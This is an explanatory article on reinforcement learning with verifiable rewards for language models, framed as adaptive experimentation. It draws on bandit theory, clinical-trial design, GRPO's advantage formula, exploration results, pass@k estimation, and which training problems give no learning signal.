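# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as adaptive experimentation

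## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and in what sense is it an experiment?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a mathematics question or programming task, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that right answers become more likely. Developers apply RLVR late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large collection of documents.

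RLVR is best known for producing "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert counts OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as the first successful examples, and says the industry soon made this kind of training a priority. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, relies on a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgements of quality. RLVR does not need one when a simple check can judge the answer. Lambert was part of the group that coined the name in 2024. The group first planned to call the rewards "ground truth", but chose "verifiable" because a programming task often has no single true answer, only tests that many different programs can pass.

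Each attempt in such training can also be seen as a trial in an experiment. The model produces a response, and the result changes what it tries next. Statisticians have studied such experiments since the 1930s, at first for use in medicine, and their theory is relevant to what models can and cannot learn through RLVR. This view comes from separate papers rather than a founding text. Some contain theorems about simplified models, and others report measurements of real language models. A theorem about a model with four parameters may not hold for one with billions.

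### One training step

RLVR starts from a base model, which here means the model before the run, whether it has only been trained to predict text or has also been fine-tuned. Each training problem is a prompt, such as one of Lambert's examples, "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?"

The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from the probabilities it computes for the possible next tokens. The same prompt can therefore yield different responses. A complete response is called a rollout, and the algorithm samples a group of G rollouts for each prompt. Suppose G = 8. Two rollouts give the answer 77, four give 78 because they count 1 as a prime, and two give 58 because they stop at 17.

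A program called the verifier then scores each rollout. By convention, the model puts its final answer in a marked box, so a short pattern-matching rule can extract the number and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the verifier would run the submitted code against a set of tests and usually give 1 only if every test passes. Both scores are outcome rewards because they depend only on the finished response. A rollout that reached 77 through two mistakes that cancel out would therefore score as well as a flawless one. A process reward would also score the intermediate steps.

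The algorithm next compares each rollout with the rest of its group. The usual recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It turns the reward r_i of rollout i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

In the example the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. When a fraction m of the group is correct, a correct rollout gets √((1 − m)/m) and an incorrect one gets −√(m/(1 − m)), so a correct rollout gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. A single success among eight gets +2.65, while seven successes get +0.38 each. If all eight rollouts score the same, every difference from the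 mean is zero and the group gives no signal, so the model learns only from groups that contain both correct and incorrect rollouts.

Last comes the update to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Every token in a rollout takes on that rollout's advantage A. For each token the algorithm forms the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that wrote it, and it adjusts the parameters to increase

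min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

averaged over tokens and rollouts. The clipping stops a token from pulling any further once its probability has already moved by a fraction ε, often 0.2, in the direction its advantage favours. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The tokens that led to 77 become more likely and those that led to 78 and 58 less likely. Then the algorithm moves on to other prompts, and when it returns to this one it samples a fresh group from the changed model. Lambert notes that a run may go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, where ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples makes one or two passes.

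When *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, the scores came from a learned reward model, so it was not yet RLVR. PPO, the standard algorithm at the time, trains an additional network, about as large as the language model, to estimate a response's expected score. To save that computation, GRPO uses the group's average score as the baseline. With 64 responses to each question, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Later work kept the formula but replaced the reward model with a checker. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, uses a checker to train a model to use tools for mathematics.

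### Trials that change as results come in

In a conventional clinical trial, the investigators fix each patient's chance of receiving each treatment before the first patient arrives, often at one half. Response-adaptive randomisation changes those chances as results come in, usually so that more patients receive whichever treatment is doing better. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to W. R. Thompson, who proposed in 1933 that each new patient should receive a treatment with probability equal to the probability, given the results so far, that it is the better one. Thompson expected "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment" (quoted in Berry, 2025, *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*).

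Herbert Robbins gave the problem its modern mathematical form in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). He imagined two coins of unknown bias and a player who receives a dollar for every head. A simple rule is to keep a coin after heads and switch after tails. Robbins showed that in the long run this rule loses at most about 17 cents a toss compared with knowing the better coin, whereas picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose 50 cents. He then described a rule whose average loss shrinks to zero. The player tosses the coin with the better record, except at scheduled moments, when the player must toss a particular coin whatever its record. The scheduled tosses become an ever smaller share of the total, but they never stop, so an unlucky start cannot make the player abandon the better coin permanently.

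This became known as the multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. Each option is an arm, and the learner sees the reward only of the arm it pulls. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence, 2015) defines regret as the gap between the learner's total reward and what an oracle would have received by choosing the best arm every time. If one treatment cures 60% of patients and another 40%, a trial that splits 100 patients evenly has an expected regret of ten cures, because fifty patients each had a chance of being cured that was 20 percentage points lower. If the learner also sees some information before each choice, called the context, such as a patient's age or a biomarker, the problem is a contextual bandit. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes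 the contextual bandit as the special case of reinforcement learning in which every episode lasts one decision, so the learner's choice doesn't affect which context comes next.

A learner may want to earn as much as possible along the way, or to know at the end which arm is best, and these aims conflict. Berry works through a trial with four patients and two treatments, where nothing is known beforehand about either treatment. If the first treatment cures patient one but fails patient two, its expected cure rate returns to one half, the same as that of the untried treatment. Patient three should still receive the untried treatment, because the doctor will learn more from its result about how to treat patient four. Choosing treatments this way throughout the trial cures 5/9 of patients on average, compared with 1/2 for any plan that ignores the results.

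A trial that shifts patients too quickly towards the treatment that seems better can fail to show whether it really is better. In a 1985 trial of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, an adaptive rule assigned eleven critically ill newborns to the machine, all of whom lived, and one to conventional treatment, who died. A single control patient convinced few people, and a second trial with fixed randomisation followed. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013) explain in *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials* that shifting patients towards the leading treatment can considerably reduce a trial's power to detect a real difference. Chance results early in a trial can also lead the rule to assign more patients to the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of trials with up to 200 patients in which Thompson's rule had, in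 the worst case considered, a 43% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the inferior treatment than to the better one.

### Prompts, responses and the verifier

The clinical vocabulary carries over to RLVR almost line by line.

| Clinical trial | Bandit problem | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with known characteristics | Context | Prompt |
| Treatment | Arm | Response |
| Rule for assigning treatments | Policy | The model's probabilities over responses |
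| Measured outcome | Reward | The verifier's score |

A response of a thousand tokens can be treated as one pull of one arm, even though the model made a thousand choices in writing it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that this loses nothing statistically, because each choice just adds a known token to the text, and only the reward is uncertain. This applies when the model writes a solution by itself, but not when it runs a search partway through and has to read results it couldn't predict.

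In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced RLVR to a batched contextual bandit and trained models with it. In each round, the model makes one rollout for each of 32 prompts, and the raw reward of 0 or 1 replaces the advantage. They ran this on three small models, of between half a billion and about a billion parameters, and two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy on unseen test problems rose by between 0 and 60 percentage points. Both extremes came from OLMo, which went from 0% to 60% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K but stayed at 19% on MATH. Adding GRPO's advantage raised accuracy by at most another 10 points.

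So the bare bandit is enough for learning to happen, at least at this scale, but the gains may overstate how much mathematics the models learned. All three models began at 2% or less on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, though they already solved 9 to 22% of the much harder MATH test problems. Models that can solve those problems would be expected to do better on arithmetic, so much of the early improvement on GSM8K may have come from learning to put the answer where the verifier looks for it.

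*The Era of Exploration* (Jiang, 2025) separates "world sampling", the choice of which problems to work on, from "path sampling", the choice of which attempts to make at a given problem. In RLVR, path sampling adapts automatically because the algorithm updates the same policy that generates the next rollouts. Each success makes similar responses more likely in future. The sampling adapts in batches, as in a trial that enrols patients in groups. All eight rollouts on the prime-number problem come from the same version of the model, so none benefits from the results of the others.

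The choice of prompts adapts only if the designer builds that in. The plain method draws prompts at random from a fixed collection. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a common variant, DAPO, that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect rollout, so the prompts that count towards the update depend on the results. Other methods use a prompt's past successes and failures to decide whether to skip it before generating any new rollouts.

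### Where the comparison strains

Robbins's player could toss both coins as often as the schedule required. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens, and a training run can try only a tiny fraction of them. Many bandit algorithms start by pulling every arm once, which is impossible here. The responses a run can find depend on where the base model already puts its probability. It often makes more sense to treat a family of similar responses as one arm. For example, the six wrong rollouts on the prime-number problem contain only two distinct mistakes, one in four of the rollouts and the other in two.

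In the simplest bandits the arms are independent, so a result on one does not change the estimates for the others. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update made on one prompt changes the policy on all of them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) includes this sharing even in a toy model, where four parameters set the probabilities of all responses to all prompts, so updates from different prompts can interact. This sharing makes training worthwhile, because practice on one problem can improve the model on problems it has never seen. It also means that progress on one problem can undo progress on another, which cannot happen when the arms are independent. Xie and colleagues say RLVR is harder than a batched contextual bandit in two ways: it is concerned with performance on unseen problems, and the learner starts from a base model whose workings nobody can inspect.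 They say it is easier in another way, because the verifier always gives the same response the same score. A single reward of 1 therefore shows that the response was as good as any, whereas a doctor would need many patients to learn as much about a treatment.

For exploration, the most important difference is in how the two methods handle uncertainty. Thompson's rule uses the full record of outcomes, so it treats a treatment that failed three times in four quite differently from one that failed 300 times in 400. GRPO has only the model's current probabilities, and a low probability may mean that a response has failed repeatedly or that the model has never tried it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that standard pipelines discard each rollout after one use. They add a separate bandit learner on top of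 the training loop, with stored rollouts as its arms, to choose which ones the model should learn from next. Foster and colleagues call the ordinary approach passive exploration: the model samples from its own probabilities, with no mechanism that favours novelty. Jiang adds that methods which use uncertainty to direct exploration generally require too much computation to run exactly on language models, and that approximations to them were not widely used by mid-2025. Passive exploration can be enough under some conditions, and theorems about regret make those conditions precise.

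Finally, failures during training do little harm. A patient on the worse treatment may die, whereas a wrong answer about prime numbers wastes a little computing time. Few developers care how many rollouts failed if the finished model is good, so Foster and colleagues judge an algorithm by its final policy. They count sampled responses and calls to the verifier separately, because some checks, such as formal proof checking, can be slow or expensive. Of the two classical aims, RLVR is therefore closer to finding the best option by the end than to earning reward along the way. Its update rule, however, belongs to the tradition of earning reward along the way, because it shifts probability towards whatever has just succeeded, as the ECMO trial did, and has nothing like Robbins's scheduled tosses to ensure that neglected options are still tried.

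### Success over many attempts

If finding a good response matters more than producing one every time, accuracy on a single attempt is too narrow a measure. Researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. For a problem with success probability p, the chance that one rollout is correct, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.01 on each try, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, but its pass@256 is about 92%. This is because the chance that all 256 tries fail is 0.99^256, or about 7.6%.

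In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in general use. Draw n rollouts for a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k rollouts that contain no correct one. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it gives the true value on average, and a benchmark score is its mean over all the problems. Putting the observed success rate c/n into the formula for pass@k looks equivalent, but it gives answers that are too low on average, because that formula is a curve and the errors in c/n do not cancel. For a problem with p = 0.01, n = 200 and k = 100, the shortcut averages about 55% when the true value is 63%.

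Chen and colleagues also found that the best sampling temperature depends on how many attempts count. One of their models did best on a single attempt at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps it close to its most probable answers, and did best over 100 attempts at 0.8, which makes the samples more varied. RLVR concentrates the model's probability on what has worked, so it might raise pass@1 but do little for pass@256, or even lower it. Researchers dispute how often that happens and what it would mean.

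Viewing RLVR as an experiment raises three questions. Which problems contribute little to training, given that the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail? How does the choice of samples affect what the model learns, including which of several correct solutions it keeps producing? Can training give a model abilities that its base model lacks, or does it only make reliable what the base model could already do once in a hundred tries?

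## Why can training succeed without deliberate exploration?

A bandit learner that ignores the uncertainty in its estimates can settle on a bad arm and never leave it. GRPO also ignores this uncertainty, yet it often raises a model's accuracy a great deal. The most promising explanation, so far proved only for simplified bandits, is that a good base model starts with many good arms, so a learner that settles early usually settles on one of them.

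### How early luck gets locked in

Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, is the standard example of a learner that doesn't track its own uncertainty. It records the average reward μ̂_i of each arm i and picks arm i at time t with probability proportional to exp(η_t μ̂_i), where η_t is an inverse temperature. When η_t is zero, every arm is equally likely, and as it grows, the probability of picking the arm with the highest average approaches one. Cooling, or annealing, means raising η_t over time.

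*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) showed that cooling can fail in two ways. Let Δ be the gap between the average rewards of two arms, and let η_t be the inverse temperature at time t. If η_t grows more slowly than about log(t)/Δ, the learner pulls the worse arm too often, even if it knows both averages exactly. If η_t exceeds 2 log t from the start, regret grows in proportion to time on at least one two-armed problem. The proof of this second result covers only fast cooling, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to any steadily cooling schedule. A schedule that stays warm for a while and then cools sharply avoids both problems, but to set it the learner must know the gap and the length of the run in advance.

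The problem in the proof has a safe arm that always gives a reward of 1/2 and a better arm that gives 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and otherwise 0. Suppose Δ = 0.1 and η_t = 4 log t, and the learner begins by pulling each arm once. In 40% of runs, the better arm gives 0 on that first pull. Its average is then 0, compared with 0.5 for the safe arm, so the learner picks it at time t with probability 1/(1 + t²), which is 10% on the third pull, 1% on the tenth and 0.01% on the hundredth. This probability shrinks so fast that the learner has a 68% chance of never trying the better arm again. About 27% of all runs therefore abandon the better arm permanently after the first pull. Each of those runs loses 0.1 per pull on average, so the expected regret over 10,000 pulls is at least 270.

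As a remedy, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues add random noise to each arm's average, scaled by 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. A rarely pulled arm gets a lot of noise, so it still has a chance of being chosen. This version achieves near-optimal regret without knowing the gap or the length of the run. GRPO has no counterpart to this noise, because it samples at the same temperature however often the model has tried a response.

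GRPO also benefits from updating its probabilities more gently than softmax exploration does. It is a policy-gradient method, so it nudges the scores behind the probabilities after each result instead of recomputing them from average rewards. In the simplest such method, the score of an arm that the learner did not pick changes only in proportion to the arm's current probability, so a rare arm's score falls more and more slowly. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) credits these gentler updates with ensuring that the learner eventually converges on the best arm. But a training run can try only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so eventual convergence cannot be the whole explanation for its success.

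### Many good arms

The simplest learner is greedy. It pulls every arm once, then always pulls the arm with the best average reward. On an ordinary bandit, its regret can grow linearly with time. But Jedor and Louëdec (2021) proved in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* that it is near-optimal on problems with very many arms if it uses only a random subset of them.

Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, identified a condition under which this happens. Each arm has a success rate drawn at random from a distribution Γ. The distribution is β-regular if there are positive constants c₀ and C₀ such that, for every small ε,

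c₀ ε^β ≤ Γ([1 − ε, 1]) ≤ C₀ ε^β

The middle term is the share of arms whose success rate is within ε of perfect. A smaller β means more arms are nearly perfect. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 10% of arms are within 0.1 of perfect and 1% are within 0.01, so β = 1.

For β = 1, with m arms and T pulls, the greedy learner's expected regret is at most of order m + T/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The m term comes from trying every arm once. The T/m term arises because the best of m evenly spread arms falls short of perfect by about 1/m, and the learner may incur that shortfall on every pull. With T = 10,000 and m = 100, each term is 100, so the total is 200, or 0.02 per pull. Ten arms would give 10 + 1,000, and a thousand arms 1,000 + 10, so the best number of arms is about √T. These figures omit constants as well as logarithms, so they indicate only the rough scale of the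 regret.

The greedy learner drops an arm as soon as its average falls below another's. With two arms, it can lose the only good one this way. Among 100 arms with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten succeed at least 90% of the time. The learner can drop several of these by mistake and still have good ones left, because some of them will never have a run of failures bad enough to lose the lead.

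Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, extended the result to a cooling softmax, with RLVR in mind. Unlike the greedy learner, a softmax learner always gives some probability to arms other than the current leader. They call this leakage, and their proof shows that it costs little because most of it lands on other good arms. Up to an overall constant, they bound the regret by

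m + Tδ + m(1 + log(1/δ)) + (1/δ) Σ exp(−η_t δ) + T exp(−cmδ)

where δ is the shortfall at which an arm stops counting as good, c is a constant and the sum runs over all T pulls. The fourth term is the leakage. Take δ = log(T)/m and η_t = (2/δ) log t, the settings in their simulations. An arm that is worse by δ then has its weight cut by a factor of t², so the leakage adds up to a finite amount however long the run lasts. For T = 10,000 and m = 100, δ is 0.092 and the first four terms are 100, 921, 339 and about 10. The last term covers the unlucky case in which too few arms are good, and a large enough δ makes it negligible. So leakage contributes less than 1% of the bound, which is again of order m + T/m once the logarithms are dropped.

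In the simulations, ignoring uncertainty increased regret only when there were few arms. With 20 arms, evenly spread success rates and 50,000 pulls, average regret was 1,056 for the greedy learner and 604 for the softmax learner, but 102 for Thompson's rule, which tracks uncertainty. With 400 arms and 5,000 pulls, softmax did slightly better than Thompson's rule, at 398 against 444. Making good arms rarer by raising β from 0.3 to 5 multiplied the greedy learner's regret by nine with 50 arms, but by only 2.3 with 400.

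A language model has a further advantage that the theorem does not cover. Before reinforcement learning starts, the base model already ranks responses by giving them different probabilities, without having to try each one. Overman and Bayati imitated this by giving the learner a prior estimate of every arm. With 2,000 arms, 50,000 pulls and accurate estimates, the softmax learner's regret fell from roughly 2,000 to 77, compared with 908 for Thompson's rule with the same estimates. Even with very noisy estimates, the softmax learner's regret was only 174. With 20 arms and noisy estimates, however, its regret was much higher than that of Thompson's rule, 588 compared with 123, because there were too few good arms to make up for the errors in the estimates.

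Applying this to RLVR means treating each family of similar responses, or solution mode, as an arm. A base model that produces correct responses reasonably often then corresponds to a β-regular distribution. Overman and Bayati call their result "far from a model of what happens in GRPO". Their model has no prompts or token sequences, and its arms are independent. Nobody has extended the proof to GRPO's setting.

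The condition also effectively fails on a prompt where almost no response is good. A tiny c₀ might still satisfy the definition, but the bound's constants depend on c₀, so the guarantee becomes worthless. If one solution mode in 100,000 works, a sample of 100 modes has a 0.1% chance of containing it. Otherwise, any probability the leading mode loses goes to other modes that also fail.

### RLVR with one prompt and one rollout

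If good responses are common enough, a very crude learner should succeed. Hu, Xie and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026) on three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each on a single problem, with one rollout per round and the raw reward of 0 or 1 in place of an advantage. The model therefore learns only from correct answers, since a wrong answer contributes nothing to the update except a small penalty for drifting from the reference model. On the problem of finding how many hours a school nurse needs to check 90 children at two minutes each, Llama's success rate rose from about 10% to 100% after about 200 rounds.

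Llama's accuracy on the whole MATH test set rose from about 2% to 40% in the same run. Practice at multiplying 90 by 2 is very unlikely to have taught it competition mathematics, so formatting may again explain much of the gain. OLMo also learned to solve its training problems, but its test accuracy did not improve.

The researchers then changed one design choice at a time:

| Change | Effect on the training problem | Effect on test accuracy |
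|---|---|---|
| GRPO's advantage instead of the raw reward | No faster, and more erratic for Llama | No gain |
| Four rollouts per round instead of one | Llama needed about 100 rounds instead of 200, but twice as many rollouts in total | No gain |
| A problem the model solves less than 5% of the time | Learned in about 400 rounds | Rose, then fell below the starting level |
| Rewards of −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1 | Not learned | Fell |

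The third row shows that one rollout per round can find a rare success if training keeps returning to the same problem, but that this can damage the model's other abilities. Using GRPO's advantage prevented the collapse in two of five runs for Llama and three of five for Qwen. The failure with negative rewards is more surprising, because standard bandit algorithms are hardly affected when every reward shifts by the same amount. A likely reason is that a penalty makes one wrong response less likely without indicating which of the many alternatives should replace it.

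More rollouts did help when training covered a whole dataset. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with 32 prompts per round, increasing the rollouts per prompt from 1 to 64 raised test accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of prompts, with eight rollouts each, changed accuracy by between −2 and +5 points. Much of the benefit of a larger group may come from a better baseline for comparison. Using one fresh rollout, with seven stored from earlier rounds as the comparison, worked about as well as using eight fresh ones. For OLMo on MATH, even the largest group added only 4 points. Both studies used small models and mathematics problems, but both found that the pairing of model and data can matter more than the details of the algorithm.

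### Steps that are too large

A learner can also fail by changing too much at once. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, studied how the success probability p on one prompt responds to the size of an update. They average the directions in parameter space that would make each correct response more likely, do the same for the incorrect responses, and call the difference between the two averages the gradient gap. A small step of size η changes the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), by approximately

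Δμ η + (V⁺ − V⁻) η²

up to constant factors. Here Δμ measures how well the step lines up with the gradient gap, and V⁺ and V⁻ measure how unevenly the step affects the correct and the incorrect responses.

A training step that favours correct responses on average can still lower the odds of success if it is too large. Suppose a step multiplies the weight of every correct response by e^η, that of half the incorrect responses by e^(3η) and that of the other half by e^(−3η). The average exponent is then η for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. With η = 0.1, the total weight of the correct responses grows by 10.5% and that of the incorrect ones by 4.5%, so the odds of success improve. With η = 1, the correct responses grow by a factor of 2.7, but the incorrect ones grow by a factor of 10 because half of them grow by a factor of 20, and the odds fall by almost three quarters.

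Suk and Duan prove that if Δμ stays above some minimum, the failure rate shrinks exponentially when the step size is below a threshold proportional to that minimum. They also construct a problem in which steps above the threshold keep lowering p until it reaches zero, even though every step points in the right direction. This collapse doesn't depend on bad luck, unlike the lock-in of a softmax learner. They think this is plausible for language models because a prompt usually has many kinds of wrong answer and only a few kinds of right one.

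The safe step size also shrinks as responses get longer, which may be why dividing an update by response length stabilises training. As the success rate p approaches 1, the safe step size shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p, while GRPO's effective step shrinks only as √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, 1 − p is 0.01 and √(p(1 − p)) is about 0.1. Suk and Duan suggest that this mismatch may be why some runs stall just short of perfect accuracy. Their three GRPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the predicted relation between accuracy and accumulated progress along the gradient gap, but did not test the collapse.

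De Vries, Lawrence and Dai found in *Follow the Winners* (2026) that noisy rewards can also make steps too large. They gave GRPO a choice between one arm with a reward of about 10 and another whose reward averaged 0 but varied enormously. At high noise, GRPO reliably found the better arm only with a lower learning rate and 32 times as many steps. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 cannot produce swings of that size, so their test of how firmly GRPO commits is more relevant to RLVR. In that test, a learner walks down a corridor without being able to tell its positions apart, and in one position the two moves have reversed effects. The best policy is to move right with a probability of about 59%. GRPO ended up further from that mixture than their own method, which imitates the best of a few stored attempts and concentrates its probability more slowly.

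## Which problems give the learner no signal?

GRPO learns only from mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect rollouts. All G rollouts are correct with probability p^G and all are incorrect with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success probability p | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
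| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem with p = 0.99 produces mixed groups as rarely as one with p = 0.01. Losing the signal from the nearly solved problem matters little, because training could raise its success rate by at most one percentage point. The loss matters more for the nearly unsolvable problem, because a rare success may contain a method that the model hardly ever uses, and a run that never samples that method cannot make it more common. With p = 0.001 and groups of eight, about one visit in 125 produces a mixed group, so a run that visits the problem ten times has an 8% chance of getting one.

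In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. About 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, and 17% of groups of 64 would give none. The model had failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded every time on 7.2%. Bay and Yearick count these 11.2% as giving no signal at any group size, but that is true only if p is exactly 0 or 1. A problem with p = 0.01 has a 53% chance of producing 64 failures, so more attempts would probably solve some of the 4.0%.

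The mix of problems that give no signal also changes during training. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems with starting difficulties taken from Big-Math, and the share of groups without a signal rose towards one as the learner mastered the problems. A high share late in training can therefore mean that the learner has succeeded.

### How much weight each problem gets

Even with unlimited rollouts, an algorithm pushes harder on some problems than on others, depending on its objective, the quantity that training tries to increase. This is easiest to see in a model with one correct and one incorrect response, whose only parameter is the log-odds of success, θ = log(p/(1 − p)). A small increase in θ raises the log-probability of the correct response at a rate of 1 − p and lowers that of the incorrect response at a rate of p. The average push on θ is each response's advantage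 times the rate at which its log-probability changes with θ, weighted by how often the response occurs.

The plain policy gradient, which maximises p, uses the raw reward of 1 or 0. Only correct responses count, and they occur with probability p, so the push is p(1 − p). In very large groups, GRPO's advantage is (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) for a correct response and −p/√(p(1 − p)) for an incorrect one, so its push is

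[p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p))

A third option is to maximise log p. Its gradient is the average over correct responses alone, so the push is 1 − p.

| | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | Maximising log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, very large groups | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 0.99 |
| p = 0.5, very large groups | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p = 0.99, very large groups | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 0.01 |
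| p = 0.01, groups of 8 | 0.0087 | 0.026 | 0.067 |

Changing the learning rate rescales a whole column, so only comparisons within a column are informative. With very large groups, the plain gradient gives a problem at p = 0.01 only 1/25 as much weight as one at p = 0.5. GRPO gives it a fifth as much, and maximising log p gives it twice as much. Some papers describe GRPO as favouring extreme problems because it shifts weight towards them compared with the plain gradient. Others describe it as favouring medium problems because it still gives those the most weight.

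The result for GRPO also holds for more than two responses. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that, in large groups, GRPO's gradient for any policy is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that every rule for sampling prompts also amounts to a choice of objective.

The last row of the table gives the average push with groups of eight, using the group's mean as the baseline. At p = 0.01, maximising log p loses over nine tenths of its push, because 92% of groups contain no success to amplify. GRPO loses about three quarters. The plain gradient loses only an eighth at every p. Its average push on a hard problem was already tiny, and with small groups that push comes from the few groups that contain a success.

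The choice of objective still matters in practice. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small network to solve mazes, and approximately maximising log p with four rollouts per maze worked better than using the plain gradient with 128. It also trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts each. Throughout training, the log p method found at least one correct rollout for more problems than GRPO did, and it matched or beat GRPO on four test sets.

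### Do larger groups solve the problem?

Larger groups can restore the lost signal when the success rate p is low, but not when it is zero. At p = 0.01, raising the group size G from 8 to 64 raises the chance of at least one success from 8% to 47%. It takes about 0.69/p rollouts to have an even chance of one, which is 69 rollouts at p = 0.01, 693 at p = 0.001 and nearly 7,000 at p = 0.0001.

A larger group is also no better at finding successes than the same number of rollouts spread over several visits. Eight groups of eight have the same 47% chance of finding at least one success as one group of 64, if the model doesn't change between visits. But the larger group does bring GRPO's average push closer to its large-group value. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of that value takes 11 rollouts at p = 0.5 but 69 at p = 0.05, which is one reason some methods give hard problems more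 rollouts.

Extra rollouts don't always help enough. In *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the term exploration stagnation for a run in which the model stops solving new training problems and so cannot learn from the ones that remain. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they compared two ways of retrying problems on which every rollout had failed. Retries with a hint listing the model's earlier wrong answers led to a pass@1 about 7 points higher, averaged over six mathematics test sets, than ordinary retries, which sampled again from the same distribution.

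### Correct responses that the model did not sample

A mixed group can still miss a correct method, and GRPO then does nothing specifically to encourage it. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues proved this for a simplified policy in which every possible response b has its own score. One update changes that score by

η(A_b − Cπ_b) if the model sampled b, and −ηCπ_b if it did not

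where η is the learning rate, A_b is the response's advantage, π_b is its current probability and C is the sum of the group's advantages. In GRPO the positive and negative advantages cancel, so C is zero and the scores of all unsampled responses stay the same, whether they are correct or not. Yu and colleagues call this cancellation advantage symmetry.

In a real language model, the probabilities of unsampled responses also change because responses share parameters. Yu and colleagues point out that these changes depend on how similar an unsampled response is to the sampled ones, and carry no information about whether it is correct.

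They then broke the symmetry by dividing the advantages of correct rollouts by ten, which makes C negative. By the formula, the score of every unsampled response then rises in proportion to its current probability. This is a crude way to explore, because it raises the scores of wrong responses as well as right ones and raises those of the rarest responses least. It also does nothing in a group where every rollout fails, because all the advantages there are zero.

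Yu and colleagues tested the change on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH with groups of eight. It improved pass@k over GRPO on all three test sets, but sometimes made training unstable later on. When they instead multiplied the advantages of correct rollouts by ten, the model's outputs became much less varied and its success rate over many attempts fell. Forcing the outputs to be more varied also made results worse, so added randomness does not explain the improvement.

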